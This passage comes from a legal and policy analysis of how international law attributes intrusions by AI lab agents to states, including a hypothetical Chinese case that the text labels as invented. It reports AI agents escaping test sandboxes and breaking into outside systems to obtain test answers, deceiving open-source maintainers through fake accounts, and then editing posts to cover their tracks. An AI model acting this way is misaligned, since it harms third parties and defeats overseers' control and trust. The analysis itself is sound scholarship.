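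The official's knowledge matters more. If the official asked for "the unpublished figures too", knowing that an unsupervised agent would probably break in to get them, the request is hard to distinguish from an order to break in. In early 2026 an official could have been honestly unaware of that risk. After that summer's disclosures, ignorance would be a less convincing excuse, especially for an official who picked a lab because its agents were hard to stop.

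Under the control test, a government that hires a company could reduce its exposure by not watching the company's agent. Officials might have effective control of the operation if they watched the agent live, saw it meet a refusal, and let it continue when they could have switched it off, but not if they never looked. A government can't reduce its exposure this way when it runs the agent itself, so it matters a good deal legally whether government or company staff start the agent.

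### A government body's agent misbehaves

Something close to the first version happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, when an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. The Institute, a British government body that evaluates frontier models, published a preliminary report on 4 August. The law firm Lowenstein compared the report with similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

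The Institute's staff had deliberately connected the agent to the internet and turned off the model provider's cyber safeguards to measure the agent's full capabilities, so this was not an escape. The agent researched a maintainer of a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used invented accounts to make its proposals appear to have independent support, and sent messages meant to get people, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. After a human reviewer challenged one of its proposals, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The Institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. GitHub suspended the agent's account.

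The agent's activity is easy to attribute to the United Kingdom under Article 4, because the Institute's staff ran the test as part of their official job. This is so even though no minister wanted it and the Institute can't say when, if ever, the agent "understood" that the people were real.

It is much less clear that Britain breached any obligation. Lying to a volunteer programmer is neither force nor coercion of another state over its own affairs. The remaining possibility is a violation of sovereignty, but the British government doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule. Even on France's stricter view, posting misleading proposals on a public website is hardly an intrusion. If somebody in Lyon had run the code and the agent had taken over his computer, France would have a serious complaint, and Britain couldn't answer it by pointing out that the agent had acted on its own.

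The Medicare intrusion in Australia was almost the reverse of the British incident. An agent got into a foreign government's server, so there was arguably a breach of sovereignty, but no state had sent it. Neither incident seems to make a state responsible, though an ordinary reader would probably find the Australian one more alarming and the British one more embarrassing for a government.

### Investigating without a confession

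OpenAI told Australia who had entered its portal, but Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, did not know at first who had entered its systems. In July 2026 an intruder spent about four and a half days in its production systems. The company detected the intrusion, announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been isolated, but had escaped through a software flaw and searched for the test answers.

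During those five days Hugging Face had only the traces to guess from. Open Forum's *Running amok*, by two analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the company first suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier AI lab, "presumably Chinese". The analysts may have added the nationality, because the post they quote from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, mentions only a frontier lab, which he suspected because of the attacker's sophistication. If so, he was right to suspect a frontier lab but wrong to think the attack was deliberate.

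A government could easily mistake an intrusion by an AI lab's agent for a state operation. Investigators have often treated great skill as a sign of state backing, since few others had the resources for it, but it may now mean only that somebody was running a very good model. The target can be just as misleading. In the Hugging Face intrusion, no human picked the target, and the models were trying to get the answers to a test, a motive few investigators would consider. A ministry that asks who would benefit from such an intrusion might find no answer, or might settle on a foreign intelligence service.

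Some victims don't investigate because they never notice the intrusion. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. A test environment that should have been closed had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and says none of them had noticed. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from company disclosures, so nobody can say how many other intrusions there have been.

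The Medicare case shows how a friendly government treats an accident after the responsible company has explained it. Australia is an American ally, it lost some aggregated statistics that it has since published, and it got a technical briefing from OpenAI. OpenAI had said that nobody asked the agent to break in, so Marles could tell reporters the same. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes the company as saying it was also helping the affected organisations with their investigations. The Australian government might have called the US government if the agent had shut down a hospital, and might have called much sooner if it had discovered the intrusion itself.

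### A thought experiment: the same intrusion in Beijing

The rest of this section is invented. Suppose the agent had been researching Chinese rather than Australian spending. On 19 June it fails to get data from one Chinese health institute, then enters a portal run by the health ministry and does the same things it did in Australia. OpenAI tells nobody. In late August the ministry's security staff find traces of the intrusion.

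The intrusion is still legally OpenAI's own act, because no American official ordered it. But the ministry can't see that, and the evidence it has looks like espionage. An unknown visitor tried a related institute first, got nowhere, and moved on to the ministry. It kept trying after the server refused it, read internal settings, listed the files, and wrote a small file and read it back. A spy preparing a larger operation might do the same things in the same order. Even with OpenAI's help, Australian officials needed twelve days after the company's email to be confident about what had happened, and the Chinese investigators have neither an email nor a briefing.

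The investigators might still trace the agent to OpenAI, since Transluce made a similar connection from public records. That would settle the technical attribution, but not the harder question of whether the American government was involved. The best evidence that it was not is the request an OpenAI researcher typed, which is stored on the company's computers in the United States. If the agent had also cleaned up its traces, as the British one did with its posts, the investigators would probably mistake that for professional caution.

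The ministry would next ask why an AI company wanted unpublished figures on Chinese medicines. Even after speaking to Altman, Albanese could only assume the reason was commercial. A Chinese official who had no such conversation might find it more plausible that an intelligence agency wanted the figures.

The timing would make matters worse, because officials who find traces of the intrusion in late August will have just read about the memorandum on private hacking, which President Trump signed on 12 August. The memorandum can't have authorised the intrusion, which happened nearly eight weeks earlier, in June, and it covers criminal groups, not health ministries. But some officials would argue that it only made an existing practice official, and Washington would have trouble disproving this.

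If the Chinese government took this to court, it ought to lose. It could show that the company was American, the target odd and the policy suspicious, but it couldn't prove that the US government had instructed or controlled the company. A competent Chinese lawyer would presumably advise the foreign ministry to blame only "an American company". The ministry could still go further in public without waiting for legal advice.

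By 12 August, OpenAI's security team has found the intrusion in its own review, and the company must decide whether to tell a Chinese ministry about the vulnerability in its server. It might well ask American officials first. If they advise it to keep quiet, that doesn't make the June intrusion an American act, because staying silent about an act is not the same as adopting it. But the US government will then know about the intrusion, and if the advice leaks, few people in Beijing will believe that the company and the government hadn't discussed it earlier.

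It would be worse still if an intelligence officer heard about the security hole and used it. That second intrusion would be an American act from the start, since the officer belongs to a state organ. The ministry's investigators would find two intrusions through the same hole, one by a research agent in June and one by an officer in August, and would almost certainly conclude that they were one operation. OpenAI could prevent this by writing to the ministry before anyone else could use the hole. Chinese officials might not believe the letter, but they could check it against their own server, which they couldn't do with a denial from Washington.

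## Whether US AI labs are seen as instruments of the US government

Officials in the imaginary Chinese ministry suspected Washington partly because the intruder came from an American AI company. Real officials' reactions would depend on what they already think of these companies. Commentators sometimes say that other countries see American labs as "instruments" of the United States, but the word covers three different opinions, and a government can hold one without the others.

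### Three ways to see a lab

- **A source of dangerous tools:** the lab makes models that somebody could use against other countries, whether an American agency, a criminal gang or a bored student. An official who names a model as a threat, or a government that builds defences against it, would be evidence of this view.
- **A participant in US operations:** the lab's staff or models help American agencies to spy or fight. The best evidence would be an official accusation that a named lab helped with a particular operation, or sanctions on the lab for helping.
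- **An arm of the state:** the lab acts for Washington as a matter of course, so whatever it does abroad is presumably Washington's doing. A government would show that it held this view if it blamed the United States for something a lab did without pointing to any official who had asked for it.

Most governments probably see Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, as a source of dangerous tools and a participant in American wars. But if its engineers broke into a rival's office in Toulouse, the French police would probably look for a commercial motive before an order from the Pentagon. Only a government that saw the company as an arm of the state would suspect a US government order first.

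### The argument that rivals would blame Washington

There is a reasonable argument that a rival government would treat a lab's intrusion as an American act:

1. American labs work for US defence and intelligence agencies.
2. The US government can direct the labs.
3. Rival governments know both of these things.
4. Some rivals assume that American companies must obey their government, as companies at home must obey theirs.
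5. So a rival that found an American lab in its systems would conclude that Washington had sent it.

The conclusion is a prediction about what officials would believe, so a factually or legally wrong premise can still support it as long as the officials believe the premise.

### What the labs do for American agencies

There is little dispute that US AI labs work for the US government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security, the agreements open the way for the companies' models to run on classified systems, up to top secret. The Pentagon had already cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified use by March, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. Western media had also reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in operations against Venezuela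 and Iran.

The reporting on Claude Mythos matters more for cyber operations. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which summarizes that newspaper's June story, the National Security Agency was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos. Just Security took the June reporting to mean that Anthropic was supporting offensive operations, but Small Wars Journal says nobody has confirmed such use.

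*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that by August, current and former officials were describing tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Testing whether a model can do this falls short of using it in an operation, and most of this information comes from anonymous sources. But a foreign intelligence service that read about these tests would be foolish to assume that the NSA wanted Mythos only for defence.

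This is good evidence that at least one lab takes part in the work of an American intelligence agency. We can infer little from it about what the lab does for itself, for instance if a different Anthropic team deleted a stolen file without telling the NSA.

### Can Washington tell a lab what to do?

The US government has shown that it can restrict what a lab does. Before July 2026, it issued an export-control directive, an order that limits who may receive a technology, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write that Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer.

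The order briefly barred some of the people who had invented Mythos from using it. Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper, published on 6 July, describes the order as still in force, but the administration had lifted it by mid-August.

The directive was a remarkable use of state power over a private company, but it restricted whom Anthropic could serve and did not order the company to enter a particular server. It therefore falls as far short of effective control as Israel's export licences for Pegasus did.

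Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether Washington can make a lab do something it doesn't want to do. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company give the military unrestricted use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal targeting without human oversight and mass surveillance inside the United States. Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* reports that on 27 February the administration ordered all government agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

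A company that was an arm of the state could not have refused. The dispute is therefore the strongest evidence against the claim that Washington directs the labs, at least in Anthropic's case. Three facts make it weaker than it looks:

- **A replacement was available.** Csernatoni and Pawlak note that OpenAI got a military contract within hours of the ban on Anthropic. A government that can switch suppliers that quickly may not need to command any one of them.
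- **The refusal was expensive.** In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk all their Pentagon business. Other labs will have noticed, although the contractors heard within a month that they could ignore the instruction for now.
- **The NSA went on using Mythos.** Its senior officials argued that without the model they would find it much harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

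The NSA probably got its exemption because different parts of the US government wanted different things, and the Air Force's reversal looks more like confusion than a plan. But a suspicious foreign official might conclude from the exemption that the quarrel was staged, and that Anthropic was cooperating in private while refusing in public. That conclusion isn't absurd, and the US government would have trouble disproving it.

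In early August the administration also told executives from the largest labs that it would review new models before release. Reviewers were to check whether a model could help somebody make biological weapons, break into classified American systems or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. Such a review gives officials more influence over what a lab may sell, but not control over what its engineers or agents do on a given day. It also affects the due diligence argument. If officials have tested a model and found that it can break into well-defended networks, they will struggle to claim later that they didn't know its agents might do so.

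The record therefore supports a narrower premise than the argument needs. The US government can buy from the labs, restrict them and punish them. If a lab joined the programme President Trump created in August 2026, the government could also order an intrusion through it. But there appears to be no public evidence that the government has ordered a lab to break into anything.

### What rivals know, and the law they judge by

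Chinese officials know about the labs' military work, because reporters have asked them about it at press briefings. They also know about the Anthropic dispute. The account on Fudan University's website describes the company's refusal in detail and reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's request. So a Chinese analyst has evidence both for and against seeing the labs as instruments of the US government.

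The argument that China would see American companies as obedient to their government usually starts from China's own National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. American officials cited this law when they argued that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could not refuse to spy for Beijing. If Chinese officials expect a Chinese company to help China's intelligence services, they may assume that an American company would help America's.

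This is a plausible guess about how people think, but little direct evidence supports it. None of the Chinese official statements discussed below compares American companies with Chinese ones in this way. An official who did judge Anthropic by Chinese law would have to explain how the company publicly refused its own defence ministry and stayed in business. The argument also proves less against China than its supporters think, because a duty to help when asked doesn't show that anybody asked. i-Soon, for example, stole mail before it had a buyer.

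Some Chinese scholars see the balance of power between companies and governments differently. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, writes about power concentrating in a few technology giants. Someone with that worry thinks the companies are becoming powers of their own, which is nearly the opposite of thinking they are tools of Washington.

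### From "could have ordered it" to "did order it"

A rival that accepts every premise still has to conclude that Washington ordered this intrusion. Suppose the server in the base case is in Shanghai and the lab is Anthropic. Investigators would have read that Anthropic engineers worked at the NSA, and they might well suspect that the NSA had found the missing file. But they would also see that somebody had stolen the model from Anthropic, which gave the company a good reason to act alone. If the lab had no classified work, the suspicion would rest on little more than its nationality.

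The investigators' beliefs may also differ from their government's public statements. Beijing has several reasons to exaggerate the labs' ties to Washington. Doing so would help it answer American accusations about Chinese hacking companies, and might persuade other countries to buy Chinese models. Sometimes Beijing has a reason to say less than it believes, as in the weeks before President Xi was due to visit Washington in late September 2026. The presence or absence of a public accusation is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

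Reports of private conversations partly avoid this problem. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Chinese officials privately feared somebody could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. They could fear this without believing that Anthropic takes orders from the US government. Some Chinese officials have also begun to talk privately about arms control for AI, according to the August account of the Pentagon's difficulties. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thinks they are more interested in this than in talks on nuclear weapons. Governments negotiate arms control with other governments, so these officials presumably think Washington could make the labs comply with an agreement. That doesn't mean they think Washington directs what the labs do.

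### What Chinese officials have said in public

The strongest official statement came on 2 March 2026. A Shenzhen TV reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. Mao said that the US government asks major technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, adds that China had conveyed its concerns to the US through multiple channels.

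Mao's remark is good evidence that the Chinese government sees American technology companies as participants in US operations, or at least wants others to see them that way. But she did not call them an arm of the state. She named no lab and no operation, and the talks that prompted the question had not yet produced any intrusion. She also said that the government "asks" companies to serve it, which suggests that they are separate from it.

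The defence ministry had a similar opportunity nine days later, when a reporter asked about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI and about the use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's bilingual text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, spokesperson Jiang Bin condemned the use of AI "as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations" and warned of a future like the film *The Terminator*. He blamed the military for how it used the technology and did not accuse the companies. The question implied that the Pentagon and the companies were separate parties with different wishes, and he didn't correct this.

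The statement that got the most attention was a signed article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. It lists six risks from AI and appeared on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reprinted the list the next day in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks").

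Under cybersecurity, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that "US technology companies" had recently launched. He treated them as signs of a new phase in which machines find software flaws and build attacks on an industrial scale. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now carry out complex hacking tasks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no example of an attack.

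Chen's list is strong evidence that China's intelligence chief sees the two labs as sources of dangerous tools. His omissions are almost as useful as evidence about the other two perceptions. In his passage on espionage, he accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to collect Chinese data, and separately complains that Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign AI products. He could easily have linked the two complaints by claiming that the companies pass the data to the agencies, but he didn't. In his passage on warfare, he discusses the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel without mentioning any company.

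Chen comes closest to treating companies as part of the state in his passage on technology, where he accuses "relevant countries" of protecting their lead through blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed-source ecosystems. American companies decide for themselves whether to keep their models closed, so by including closed-source ecosystems in this list, Chen attributes a business decision to a state. But this is a complaint about trade, and it is weak evidence of how his ministry would classify a hack.

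English-language readers of the state press got a milder version. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the same article at length but omits the names of both models. An editor may have cut them for space, or someone may have wanted a milder message for foreign readers just before the summit.

### Whom China accuses when it does attribute

When the Chinese government publicly attributes a cyberattack to the United States, it tends to name an agency. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Fortune (2025) reports the ministry's claim that the NSA exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to get into staff members' devices. The ministry blamed the NSA for the intrusion rather than the phone company.

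China's foreign ministry was still using this case in August 2026, when its spokesperson Lin Jian responded to the American announcement about the QTFY hackers. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that he called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and cited the NSA's attack on the time centre as proof. Washington had just exposed a Chinese company, which gave Lin a good opportunity to accuse an American one, but according to the article he accused only the NSA and the US administration.

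Chinese officials have also had several chances to describe Anthropic as speaking for the US government. In November 2025 the company accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that Lin said he was not familiar with the company's report and objected to accusations without evidence. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foreign ministry criticised Amodei for urging the US government to curb China's AI. Amodei was plainly not just carrying out the government's orders, since he had to lobby it for the policy.

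That same month, China's commerce ministry described the American complaints about distillation as a pretext for an "industrial monopoly", according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026). This comes close to reversing the usual accusation, since it implies that the US government was serving the labs' commercial interests.

Chinese state media have gone a little further than the officials. In June, *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (马, 2026), a Global Times report, said that Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing under US government coordination. Glasswing is the group of companies and other organisations that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos so they could repair their software. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe it as Anthropic's own way of restricting the model and mention no government coordination.

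Even if the Global Times is right, its report described a project to fix software and compared it with a new Chinese project. The report also quotes Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, as saying that China must have its own Mythos. Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to sound alarmed.

### Calling a company a target

A state can threaten a company without attributing the company's acts to its home government, though the two are easy to confuse. Referring to the war in Ukraine, a Russian foreign ministry official told a UN committee in October 2022 that commercial satellites that the United States and its allies used for military purposes could become legitimate targets for retaliation. He treated the satellites as part of a war effort, but he didn't claim that everything their owners did was an act of the United States.

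Whether a company is a lawful military target and whether its acts are attributable to its government are separate legal questions. Under the laws of war, an object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A railway that carries troops can meet this test even if its private owner opposes the war and runs the trains only for profit. If the same owner sent burglars into a foreign competitor's office, nobody would attribute the burglary to the government because of the troop trains. Conversely, if a company carries out a hack in peacetime on a government agency's instructions, the hack is an act of the state, but the company's offices don't become a military target, because there is no armed conflict.

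An AI lab's data centre could therefore become a wartime target because it runs a model for the Pentagon, even if a cyber intrusion by the lab's security team remained the lab's own act. A threat to bomb the data centre would be evidence that the speaker saw the lab as a participant in American operations, but it would be little evidence of whom he would blame for the intrusion.

Iranian threats against American technology firms in 2026 may rest on a company's military contracts, its buildings in the region or simply its nationality. A threat based only on nationality comes closest to treating the company as an arm of the state, because the company's own conduct would not matter. But people also punish companies for being American without believing that the US government controls them, much as the Mughal emperor's officials locked up the East India Company's staff because they were within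 reach.

The satellite warning and a threat against a technology firm do not show how Russia or Iran would classify an intrusion by OpenAI or Anthropic. Russian and Iranian officials might suspect the US government more readily than Australian officials would, but that is a guess based on those countries' relations with the United States.

### How American allies see the labs

Europe's main concern about the labs seems to differ from China's. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that European companies and governments depend on models that Washington can withdraw or whose safety rules it can press the makers to relax. In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries, and then the export-control directive shut out all foreigners. In this account, the labs can serve as instruments of American power because Washington can cut off access to their products.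 The fear that a lab would carry out an attack on Washington's behalf is a separate worry, and neither is evidence of the other.

Csernatoni and Pawlak also write for a think tank and don't speak for any government. The British government has shown that it sees Mythos as potentially dangerous by having its AI Security Institute test the model. The institute found that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, although it struggled against a network that people were actively defending. Britain would have reason to run these tests whoever might misuse the model, so they aren't evidence either way about whether it thinks Anthropic works for the US government.

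Australia's decision to blame OpenAI for the Medicare intrusion shows only that a US ally does not always see a US AI lab as an instrument of the US government.

### A verdict by country

The table gives a judgement for each perception, with the strength of the evidence.

| Government | Source of dangerous tools | Participant in US operations | Arm of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes. Strong: Chen named two models | Probably. Moderate: Mao spoke of technology companies in general | Not shown. Weak hints in Chen's complaint about closed models |
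| Britain | Yes. Moderate: its institute tested Mythos | Not established | Not established |
| Australia | Yes. Moderate: it ordered an AI review after the Medicare intrusion | Not established | Probably not. Moderate: it blamed OpenAI |
| Other European governments | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Russia | Not established | Possible. Weak: the 2022 warning concerned satellites | Not established |
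| Iran | Not established | Possible. Weak: a threat can have other grounds | Not established |

China is the only rival for which there is enough evidence to draw much of a conclusion. Chinese officials think the models are dangerous and say that technology companies serve American military aims, but they have not said that a lab's own acts are acts of the US government. This only partly supports the argument that China would automatically see a lab's intrusion as Washington's. No lab is publicly known to have broken into a Chinese government system, so Chinese officials have not yet had to decide.

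If Anthropic deleted its stolen model from a server in Shanghai, the engineers who went to the NSA would probably do more than the export-control order to convince Beijing that the US government was involved. The order showed that Washington could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but the engineers would give investigators specific people to ask about. Investigators would still need to connect those people to the server. Chinese officials might accuse the NSA without waiting for that connection, since they already believe it attacks China and are practiced at saying so.

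## What the victim state may do and how the home state can answer

A victim state can accuse the United States without proving anything, but it needs a legal justification for acts that would normally break international law. If the break-in was only a private crime, the victim state can prosecute, ask the United States for help, or take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. It can take countermeasures only if the United States itself broke international law by failing to stop the break-in, backing the people behind it or carrying it out, and it can act in self-defence only in response to an armed attack.

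### Responses that need no legal attribution

A state may apply its criminal law to foreign hackers on several grounds. Schmitt and Watts mention harm to computers on its territory, harm to its companies abroad and threats to its security. The victim state could therefore charge the lab's engineers even if they never left California. But it could arrest them only if they came within its reach or the United States handed them over. The United States has an extradition treaty with France but not with China. The victim state's police also couldn't log in to the lab's computers to collect evidence, because police work in another state without its consent violates that state's sovereignty. They would have to ask the Justice Department for the logs.

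Retorsion requires no proof. A government may expel American diplomats without giving a reason, cancel a summit or refuse visas. It can also act against the lab by blocking its access to local networks or barring it from public contracts. Sanctions usually count as retorsion, but freezing a foreign central bank's assets may breach its immunity, and an import ban may breach a trade treaty. Such measures need a further justification.

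Australia did not need to find the United States responsible in order to respond to the Medicare intrusion. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese described the intrusion in a UN speech. By November, his government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These measures may also be the most effective, because a lab that sells worldwide probably fears penalties and lost markets more than Washington fears a diplomatic protest.

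### Countermeasures

Suppose an American official asked the lab to delete its model from a server in Lyon, and France wants to take countermeasures. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, France may do so only if the United States has breached an obligation to it. Under France's broad view of sovereignty, the deletion is such a breach. France must then call on the United States to comply, and it must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights. The British government denies that a state must always give notice before responding to a cyber operation, because a warning could reveal secret capabilities.

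France may use countermeasures only to make the United States comply, not to punish it. The deletion is over, so the United States has nothing left to stop, but it would still owe compensation for any damage. France could use countermeasures until the United States paid.

The pressure must also be proportionate to the injury. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken their treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

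France must, as far as possible, choose measures it can undo. It could probably suspend a data-sharing agreement with Washington, but it could not wipe an American agency's servers over one deleted file. France also may not use force. A minority of the experts behind Tallinn Manual 2.0 would allow limited force in reply to unlawful force that falls short of an armed attack, but France couldn't rely on that view here.

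France might prefer to retaliate against the lab instead of the government. The lab's guilt isn't enough to justify hacking it, because on France's own view a French intrusion into a computer in California would violate American sovereignty. The intrusion would be excused only if the United States had itself breached international law. In the base case it has not, so if French officials hacked the lab in return, France would be the only state that had broken international law.

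### Acting when the intrusion was the lab's own

Due diligence avoids this problem, because the victim state may take countermeasures in response to the American government's own failure to act.

This argument works only if due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace, which several governments dispute. Much of the world could therefore consider countermeasures based on it unlawful. Proportionality is also harder to judge, because the victim state is responding to an official's inaction, which may have contributed little to the damage from the hack. The argument could also expose states with weak police forces to retaliation for crimes they barely understood. Due diligence requires only feasible steps, which answers much of this objection, and the United States could hardly raise it on its own behalf.

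A state can plead necessity even if nobody has done anything wrong. The plea allows it to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, provided it doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. It can't use the plea if it helped to cause the danger. The International Law Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

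In a comparable cyber case, an AI agent might be shutting down hospitals from a rented server abroad while nobody knows who runs the agent. The victim state could perhaps disable the server without first deciding whether a company or a government was responsible.

The main objection to necessity is that the state in danger judges its own case and may harm a country that did nothing wrong. The strict conditions are meant to prevent abuse. In the Danube case, the Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were uncertain and not imminent, and because it had other ways to deal with them. Necessity would also fail if the victim state could phone the lab and have it switch the agent off. In the base case there is no peril, because the engineers have deleted the file and left. Even a successful plea may leave the victim state owing compensation.

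### Self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence, but only against the gravest uses of force. Deleting a file falls far below that level, though a hack that killed many hospital patients might reach it.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a private group could commit an armed attack without any state's involvement, though a minority disagreed. Even on the majority's view, the victim state may use force only if it is necessary, so a strike on a data centre in California would be very hard to justify while the American police could turn off the machines.

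### The cost of a mistake

A countermeasure against the wrong government is unlawful even if the victim state made a reasonable mistake. In *Scenario 05*, the hypothetical case from the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the victim state's police investigate attacks on its companies. They suspect a hostile neighbour, which refuses to cooperate, so they hack into computers there and discover that two of the neighbour's military officers took part in the attacks. The officers' conduct is attributable to the neighbour, so the victim state can argue that its hack was a lawful countermeasure. If the neighbour had not been responsible, the same hack could have been unlawful, however reasonable it seemed beforehand.

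This rule puts the risk of a mistaken attribution on the state that chose to act, which could have chosen retorsion instead. That may seem harsh, since attackers try to mislead investigators and victims often have to decide quickly. In general, a government has to attribute a cyber operation only as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, and one could argue that meeting this standard should excuse an honest mistake. But then an innocent country would have to put up with an attack because someone else framed it.

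The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected its claim of self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either attack.

In the thought experiment about the Chinese health ministry, the rule would allow the United States to take countermeasures against China if China disrupted an American agency's network because an OpenAI agent had entered the ministry's portal.

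### Why companies can't take countermeasures

Tallinn Manual 2.0 rejects the argument that the lab's own break-in is a countermeasure against the country that sheltered the thief. Countermeasures excuse a state for suspending an obligation it owes to another state, and the lab owes foreign governments no such obligation. The lab has broken criminal law, which countermeasures don't affect.

Victims often know more than their governments and can move faster, as supporters of letting companies hack back point out. But a company can't negotiate for its country or decide when another state has made sufficient amends, and its mistakes could start a dispute between governments.

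A government may hire a company to carry out countermeasures on its behalf. The company's operation is then the government's own act and must meet all the conditions for countermeasures. This is a problem for President Trump's August 2026 programme, because a criminal gang's attack on Americans isn't a breach by the country where the gang keeps its server. The United States can't call an approved strike on that server a countermeasure unless that country has itself committed a breach.

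### What the home state can show

The United States doesn't have to prove its innocence in the base case, but it would be wise to try. The most convincing evidence would be something a guilty government probably wouldn't produce.

A bare denial does little to convince the victim state that the US government wasn't behind an intrusion. Prompt notice is more convincing, especially if the victim state hasn't yet noticed the intrusion, because governments rarely tell targets about their own secret operations.

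Prosecuting the engineers is probably the strongest evidence that the government wasn't behind the intrusion. Engineers who face prison have a strong reason to name any official who encouraged them, so a government with something to hide would be reluctant to charge them. An investigation has some of the same value if the victim state can see the results. If the lab's messages show engineers planning the break-in among themselves, the victim state's investigators can compare the times and commands with their own server's records, though they still can't be sure that Washington handed over everything.

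Compensation is harder to interpret because a payment can look like an admission of guilt. A government can reduce this risk by paying without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner. In the base case, it would be better for the lab to pay instead of the government. The server's owner could also sue the lab in an American court under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets people claim compensation for damage or loss caused by a violation.

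After the Medicare intrusion, the offers of amends came from OpenAI, which apologised and, The Queenslander reported, promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. This may have helped keep the matter between Canberra and the company, but it does not show whether Washington was involved.

### Could Washington point to American law enforcement?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the base case well. It covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, and the engineers broke in deliberately.

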